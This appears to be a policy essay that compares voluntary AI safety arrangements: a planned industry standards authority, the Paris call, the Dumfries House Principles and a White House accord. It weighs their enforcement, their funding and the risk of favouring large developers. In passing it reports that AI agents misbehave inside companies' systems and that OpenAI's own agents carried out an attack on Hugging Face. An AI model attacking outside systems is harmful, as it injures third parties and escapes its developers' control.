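A voluntary body cannot fine a member more than membership is worth, because the member would resign rather than pay. Suppose a developer would gain $30 million by skipping a test, and the authority would catch it half the time. Only a fine above $60 million would deter it. But if membership is worth $50 million to the developer, that is the largest fine it would accept, and the expected penalty is then $25 million, less than the gain from skipping the test.

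The authority could become more effective if membership were worth more, for example if insurers, large customers or the government required a certificate from an accredited auditor.

Government supervision protects FINRA's members as well as the public. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business. If Congress made membership of the AI authority compulsory, it would probably need to provide for a similar review. A developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep operating, so it needs that protection less.

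FINRA can miss wrongdoing despite its powers. Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm was a member for decades, and neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered his enormous fraud before he confessed in 2008.

### Would it favour its founders?

Speed is the best argument for an industry body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to open theirs within about six months of Hassabis's proposal, whereas the American government took 18 months to replace its rules on DNA screening, and test standards can go out of date faster than that. The companies also learn about many failures before anyone else, because agents usually misbehave inside the companies' own systems first.

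Another argument is about funding. Hassabis wrote that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire excellent engineers and pay for large-scale testing. The government's testing centre has a tiny budget compared with what the companies spend on a single model. This supports charging the companies, but a public agency could do that too. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, pays for much of its work on new medicines with fees from drug manufacturers.

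The strongest opposition came from smaller developers. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. 李 describes similar fears that open-source developers would struggle to take part in setting the standards. Leaving them out of the first evaluations would save them some money, but they might later have to meet standards they did not help write.

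The cost of testing could favour large companies even if everyone wrote the standards together. If a full set of tests costs $20 million, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $100 million. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would reduce this advantage, as would exempting models well below the frontier.

Open-weight developers have the further problem that they cannot monitor how people use their models, so a standard that required every developer to do so would rule out open weights. Such a rule might be justified for a model that could help people make biological weapons, because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. It would be much harder to justify for a model without dangerous capabilities, and the founders would gain customers from it in both cases. A standard that based its requirements on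 how much harm a model could do would be fairer than one that required the founders' own safeguards for every model.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Yet he signed the White House accord, agreeing to meet other companies to establish standards and best practices. He may find the accord more acceptable because its meetings produce advice, while an authority could rule that Meta had failed to meet a standard. If Meta stays out, the planned authority will not cover one of the largest American developers.

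A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which three of the same companies helped found, doubted that another organization would solve the problem. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public concern.

### The Paris call

In November six governments and ten AI companies agreed to the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, but the call remains open to new signatories.

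The companies promised to allow some independent testing, warn others early about dangers, and shut systems down when they go wrong. They also agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models, and to develop and follow common technical standards.

Disclosure would be the easiest of these promises to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has published a report on a new model. The promise on testing is looser, since a company could satisfy it by letting one team examine one model for a week. Outsiders would have to wait for an accident to judge whether a company had kept its promise to shut down a system, and they would need to know when the company first noticed the problem. Even a company that means to act quickly may not know that it has to. OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the Hugging Face attack only after the attack had ended.

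Cohere's signature suggests that Gomez objects more to who writes the rules than to having them. Mistral's signature is less reassuring, because the company also signed the Seoul commitments and then missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. BetaKit notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the new promises.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Hassabis and Huang, to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December.

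The list of supporters is uncertain. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports only that Ditchley said people from those companies and Amazon had worked on the text, which would not by itself commit the companies to following the principles. Neither LaCasse nor Constantin mentions Meta or xAI, though neither claims to give a complete list.

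ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, lists all ten principles. Many are aspirations, such as sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly, creating more satisfying work, and widening access to education. Two are more specific. Developers should rigorously test capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and people should remain responsible for decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone medical care or freedom.

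An inspector could check the second of these by asking a court or hospital who makes the final decision, but that would test the people using AI, not the companies that built it. The principle on testing sets no standard for what counts as rigorous. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said engineers now had to put them into practice, for instance by clarifying who is accountable at each stage of a system's life (Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders get behind AI principles*). The Asilomar AI Principles needed the same work in 2017, and much of it remained undone.

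The principles could influence regulation, although Ditchley did not intend them to be a regulatory system themselves. This is because Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to approve a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027. The Associated Press reports that he has already adopted one of the principles' main themes, that people must stay in control of AI.

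### Scientists who want more than promises

In October about 400 scientists signed a letter calling voluntary commitments insufficient. Their objection applies to each of these arrangements, because no developer has to join or stay. In December Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a similar case in an open letter to Congress and proposed a standalone regulator for the major developers.

Supporters of the accord can reply that Congress had not passed a law, that an auditor hired in December is better than none, and that voluntary safety frameworks came before the laws that now require them. These are good reasons to accept the accord for now, but they do not rebut the position of the scientists, who could welcome the auditors and still want a law. The two positions conflict mainly if companies or politicians use the promises as a reason not to legislate. Trump did present the accord as an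 alternative to regulation when he said that AI companies should police themselves.

| Instrument | Signatories | Duties that outsiders could test | Who verifies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards for controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then | An auditor that each company chooses | None in the accord, but deception law may apply to false claims |
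| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are behind it; membership undecided | None until it writes its standards on testing and incident reports | Accredited auditors, and perhaps the authority itself | Not announced |
| Paris call | Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI | Disclose models' capabilities and risks; allow some independent testing | Nobody named so far | None known |
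| Dumfries House Principles | Reported to include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Keep people responsible for decisions such as criminal convictions | Nobody | None |
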